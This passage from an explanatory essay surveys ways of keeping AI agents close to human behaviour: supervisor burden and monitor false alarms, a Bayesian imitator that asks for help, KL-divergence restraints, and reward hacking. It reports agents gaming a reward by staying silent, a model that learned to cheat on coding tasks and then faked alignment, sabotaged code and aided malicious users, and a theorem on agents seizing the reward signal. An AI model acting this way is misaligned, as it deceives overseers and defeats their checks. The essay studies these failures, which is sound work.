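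A correction can also come too late. A person watching a car may have a second or two to react. An office agent can send a payment before anyone has read its plan, and the supplier's complaint may take weeks to arrive. Even a company that monitors its own agents can be slow to notice problems. OpenAI took months to discover two incidents that it rated critical.

Then there is the work involved. Zhang and Cho note that constantly supplying answers soon exhausts a human operator. Hoque and colleagues express the burden as

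burden = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching attention to the robot and back, and I is the time spent on the correction itself. For a robot arm, L may be a few seconds. For a language agent that has been working for hours, it includes reading what the agent has done. With ten requests a day, each needing 20 minutes of reading and 2 minutes of answering, the supervisor spends 3 hours and 40 minutes, nearly all of it reading. A tired supervisor is likely to save time by reading less.

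False alarms make human supervision less reliable. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The supervisor then receives about 109 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. After dismissing about eleven false alerts for every real one, the supervisor may well start dismissing real ones too. A monitor with a higher threshold for flagging actions would produce fewer alerts but miss more of the harmful actions.

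Even a timely, careful correction can be poor training data. People may not know the right action in a situation they would never have got into themselves. They may also act on something the learner can't observe, such as a child's voice from behind a parked van.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda define an imitator with a mathematical guarantee on its requests for help. It keeps training indefinitely while acting in a world that never restarts. It assigns prior weights to a list of candidate models of the demonstrator (the expert), then updates them by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action. Because the imitator doesn't count its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator, it avoids one form of self-delusion.

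At every step, the imitator considers only the most plausible candidates. It keeps a candidate if that candidate's weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates assigns to it:

p(a) = min π(a | history).

If the candidates agree, these probabilities add up to 1. If they disagree, the total is smaller, and the leftover probability, θ, is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

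Suppose one candidate model of the clerk assigns probability 0.7 to releasing a payment and 0.3 to phoning the supplier, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator releases the payment with probability 0.2, phones with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining 0.5. If both candidates assigned 0.7 and 0.3, it would never ask, because there would be no uncertainty about the clerk's probabilities, even though her choice would still be random.

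How often it asks over its lifetime is limited by

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all steps, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Since the sum of the cubes is finite, the request probability must approach zero. The total number of requests can still be infinite. If θ fell as 1/√t, for instance, the imitator would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 times in the first million.

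The bound is too loose to be useful for planning. With ten actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is about 24 trillion. The imitator did much better in a small simulation, where it recommended restaurants to a travel agency's demanding clients, using a list of about half a million candidate demonstrators. Over 20 runs, each with roughly 12,300 recommendations, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left. But the true demonstrator was on the list, which no developer could count on with a real person.

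The safety guarantee limits how much more likely an action can be under the imitator than under the demonstrator. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true demonstrator always remains among the candidates. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When the actions that the demonstrator takes on request are also counted, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. If the values of θ over a run add up to 3, that sequence of events is at most e³ (about 20) times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.

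The general theorem is weaker because requests might be concentrated in the runs that end badly. Over a fixed period, it bounds the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. This bound falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's probability of causing the event, roughly as a power of that probability's logarithm.

This theorem still allows the imitator to do something unprecedented if the demonstrator would readily do it. Cohen and Hutter prove a guarantee against unprecedented events for a different agent, which they designed to pursue reward. This agent considers the most plausible models of the world, enough to cover 95% of its belief, for example, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It lets a mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better. If the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, then with high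 probability it will never cause an event that has not happened before, though the mentor may. This holds for every event up to a chosen level of complexity, even if the designers never thought of it.

The imitator's guarantee holds only if the list of candidates includes the true demonstrator and the developer sets α well below w, whose value is unknown. It also requires an action to have the same consequences whoever chooses it, and hidden causes break this condition. For example, a payment that the clerk releases after a phone call goes to the supplier, but the imitator releases the same payment without the call, so the money may go to a fraudster.

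No computer can run the most general version, in which the candidates are all programs that compute a policy. Calculating the weights would require knowing which programs will ever produce an answer, and there is no general way to tell. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that the imitator becomes computable if the candidates are limited to programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input. That is still far from practical, because there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits to consider as programs, and a useful model of a person would be much longer. An ensemble of networks could replace the programs, as in EnsembleDAgger, but the guarantee would no longer hold if none of the networks matched the demonstrator.

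### A predictor as a restraint

Developers also use predictors to restrain agents that they train for reward. They penalize the agent for moving away from the predictor it started as, usually by its KL divergence:

KL = average over the agent's runs of Σ log [agent's probability / predictor's probability].

Keeping an agent close to a predictor of people does not guarantee that it stays close to what people do, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The people's divergence from the predictor is only 0.001, and an agent that behaves exactly like the predictor has a divergence of zero from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

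Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the human record and gives shorter programs more weight. Once something happens for the first time, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward from then on, while its total divergence from the predictor stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the new event and one number needed to find the policy. The theorem holds no matter how careful the recorded people were. This is worrying if the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want, because the highest reward may then come from something like taking control of the reward signal.

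The proof starts with any program that predicts the people well. A second program can copy the first until the new event occurs and then pursue reward. Both have made the same predictions so far, so past data does not change their relative weights. If the second is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, of the first program's weight. The same is true for every program that predicts people well, so the predictor must give reward-seeking after the event a probability of at least about one in a million. An agent can therefore switch to that behavior while keeping its total divergence from the predictor to at most about 20 bits, however long the run continues.

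More training data helps only by making new events harder to find. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was how positive another model rated the student's replies, with an empty reply scoring a middling 0.5. They allowed the agent a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm) from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation.

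The agents learned to say nothing. With 20 nats, an agent used enough of its budget near the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence, and continuing the pattern then used little more. Agents with 10 nats tried the same with moderate success. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can adopt behavior to which the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding to a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the agents differed more from human teachers than from the model that imitates those teachers.

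The experiment confirms that an agent can exploit simple behavior that a predictor fails to rule out, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that the best policies for a given reward are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment was also small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, so its tolerance for silence may be closer to the repetition loops seen in on-policy distillation.

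Whether or not the predictor is ideal, a limit on divergence per token becomes weaker as the run gets longer. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 2.6 nats over 256 tokens but 500 over 50,000, which is a common length for an agent's run. An agent could use most of those 500 nats on a single change of behavior. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the total divergence.

They also propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the imitator that asks for help. With high probability, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. This rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. But some situations may have no permitted action, so the agent must sometimes ask for help. Nobody has yet found a practical approximation that keeps the guarantee.

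### Reward hacking

The silent teachers are a mild case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A restraint delays reward hacking more than it prevents it. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained language models on a simplified reward while also measuring the one they cared about. As the models moved further from the original predictor, the real reward rose and then fell.

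In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that learning to cheat on training tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code in situations unrelated to the training tasks. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent.

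The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected the tasks, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. One remedy was to present cheating as acceptable in the training instructions. The model still cheated, but the other misbehavior largely disappeared. This makes sense if the model still works partly as a predictor. In text, a character who breaks the rules to pass a test is likely to break other rules, but a character who does the same thing with permission is not. On this interpretation, training for reward had changed the model's estimate of what kind of agent it was imitating.

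### Is imitation safer than training for reward?

Hubinger and colleagues make the strongest case for imitation. They regard carefully conditioned predictors as the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from large language models. They think that because prediction is a simple objective, training is more likely to produce a model that pursues it and has no hidden aim. A pure predictor also chooses each output only to match what would come next, so it has no reason to influence the world to make later predictions easier, unless it is predicting an agent that would do so.

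Predictors can produce whatever their data and prompts make likely, including harmful behavior. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a model to predict itself or another AI system, since the predicted system may be unsafe. They recommend predicting what humans would write. Many of today's language agents instead learned from a stronger model's transcripts. They get any safety that comes from staying close to human conduct only indirectly, through that model, which developers have usually trained for reward.

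Requests for exceptional results carry another risk. If a prompt claims to introduce a complete solution to AI safety, a good predictor has to account for how such a text could exist today. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might attribute the text to a malicious superintelligent system trying to deceive people. The operator can make the text look like a breakthrough but can't condition on its being true.

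Conditioning and training for reward differ less than they seem to. Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of conditioning. Conditioning a predictor on an event to which it gives probability p produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is exactly −ln p. Conditioning on an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 therefore moves a model about as far as the 10-nat budget allows in the teacher experiment. With either method, the model's resemblance to ordinary people guarantees less as the success an operator demands becomes rarer.

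Imitation has an advantage when the operator asks for ordinary work in familiar situations. Training a model to imitate the clerk gives it no incentive to invent new ways of moving money, while rewarding it for closing invoices might. But an imitator can still pay the fraudster, because that error doesn't require a harmful goal. Reward training can correct the error if somebody detects the fraud and the score reflects it. If the score counts only closed invoices, training will make the error more common.

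Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately keep self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence, or even design training data to produce them, because these faults limit what an agent can do. A model might then misjudge what it can control or which long plans it could complete.

Douglas and colleagues propose this idea but report no test of it. Incoherence seems the better candidate because it particularly disrupts long plans, as it did with the three diamonds in the card game. Self-delusion is a poor safeguard because it can make an agent act as though it had made a check it never made. Neither fault restricts harm that takes only one step, such as releasing a payment. Incoherence would also hinder useful long tasks. Training on the model's own output, which developers use to make agents more capable, also removes incoherence, so a developer who wanted to keep it would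 have to limit that training and accept a less capable agent.
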